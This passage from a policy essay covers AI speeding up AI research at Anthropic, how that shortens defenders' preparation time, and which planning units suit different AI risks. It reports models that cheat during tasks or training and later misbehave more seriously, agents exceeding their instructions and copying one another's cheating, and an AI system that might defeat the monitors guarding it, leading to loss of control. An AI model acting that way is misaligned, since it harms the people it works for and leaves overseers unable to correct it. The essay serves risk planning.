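METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. In 11 weeks of work, METR reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

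The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4 times. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable way to slow the spread of research methods, but it means government planners have to trust METR's judgement.

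To double the overall pace of progress, researchers would have to get much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the earlier example of Anthropic's threshold, a year at twice the normal pace brought an 81-fold gain, with computing power and algorithms each improving ninefold. If computing power only triples as usual, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

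Cotra estimates a range of roughly four to nine times, and guesses that the true figure is now closer to ten because researchers have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that researchers could soon be improving the systems that speed up their own work, at a rate that past trends don't predict well.

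The effect on defenders depends on who speeds up. The table uses the 18-month job again, on the assumption that developers who don't speed up reach the capability when they otherwise would have.

| Who speeds up | Capability first appears | Widely available | How late defenders finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | Month 13 | 5 months |
| Only the leader, to twice the pace | Month 2 | Month 13 | 5 months |
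| Everyone, to 1.4 times the pace | Month 3 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Everyone, to twice the pace | Month 2 | Month 6½ | 11½ months |

If only the leader speeds up, utilities have as much time as before, provided the leader keeps its model safe. They have less time if other developers also speed up, either by using AI in their own research or by copying the leader's models and methods. METR assessed only Anthropic, so it is unclear how much other companies have gained. Defenders could speed up too. If AI development moved at twice the pace and AI also halved the 18 months defenders need, they would finish only two and a half months late, but AI can't do much to shorten budget approvals or equipment deliveries.

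Somebody therefore has to watch the pace of research inside each leading company, because testing one finished model isn't enough. A company's own warning may come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the filing came almost four months later, about as long as the entire warning period in the example.

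### Harm that can't wait for a defence

Utilities are better off if only the leader speeds up than if the whole industry does, but a lone leader creates a different danger. In the example, the leader has the capability to itself for 11 months instead of nine. In that time, a company, a government or a thief with sole possession of a powerful enough system might do harm so large or lasting that later defences couldn't undo it.

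Nothing publicly known about AI in 2026 amounts to this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and used its brief lead to help defenders, but a government that stole the model or built one in secret would have no reason to announce it. The main precautions are protecting the weights and controlling who can use the model, and both apply to the few systems that could give someone such a lead.

Other attacks may have no defence that a country can afford. One example could be an attack with a new virus that spreads faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. Governments could then use a forecast of wide availability only to learn when the danger begins. Developers could leave the relevant information out of training data, and governments could restrict the materials an attacker needs, though other developers would probably reach the same capability eventually.

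Even a delay that nobody uses to prepare has some value here. If there were a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year once the capability was widely available, delaying its spread by three years would avoid a roughly 6 percent chance of an attack during that time. Planners should still be slow to conclude that a threat can't be defended against, because masks and early detection might save many lives even if they couldn't stop an outbreak.

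### Badly trained models will spread too

Toner limits her argument for adaptation to misuse and excludes loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. She argues that societies have long experience of adapting when dangerous people get more powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. She is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work for loss of control. She is more hopeful about controls on the most advanced systems. For example, export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of them.

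One reply is that careful training at the leading companies won't be enough, because badly trained models will spread too. Gray Swan's results give this some support. All four open-weight models cheated at least four times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, and anyone can retrain them to behave worse. Faisal also describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Hospitals and utilities will therefore need to keep backups, watch for unauthorised actions and limit what any agent can reach, whichever company trained it.

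This argument works well for defences against models that are already widespread, and planners should base those defences on the worst conduct they expect from an easily downloaded model. It works less well for the most capable new systems. Ordinary security works only if the people and software guarding a system can notice what an agent does and stop it. If an AI system ever becomes able to defeat those guards, it will probably do so first at a leading developer, before most organisations have heard of it.

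The table gives the planning unit, meaning whatever planners need to assess to decide when to act, that fits each risk best.

| Risk | Planning unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack weakly defended utilities | The capability, from any supplier | Repairs take months or years and work whichever model the attacker uses |
| Someone uses AI to help make a known virus | The capability, plus each model while few have it | Screening and stockpiles help against any supplier, but they take so long to build that delay is valuable |
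| An attack has no affordable defence | Each model that could help, and the materials required | No realistic buffer is long enough |
| An agent cheats or exceeds its instructions | Each model, tested in the way customers will use it | Training shapes conduct, and agents can copy one another's cheating |
| Badly behaved open-weight models spread | The capability, assuming poor conduct | Anyone can run or retrain them, so the organisations that could suffer need their own protection |
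| Models cause harm during internal tests or research | All of a developer's internal activity | The harm can happen before release, and only the developer can see it coming |
| AI speeds up AI research | The pace of research at each leading developer | The evidence is inside the companies, and faster progress could bring every other deadline forward |
| The first holder does decisive harm | The organisation that holds the most advanced system | Others may have no time to build a defence |
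| People lose control of a highly capable system | Each frontier model, from training onwards | Adapting afterwards may be impossible |
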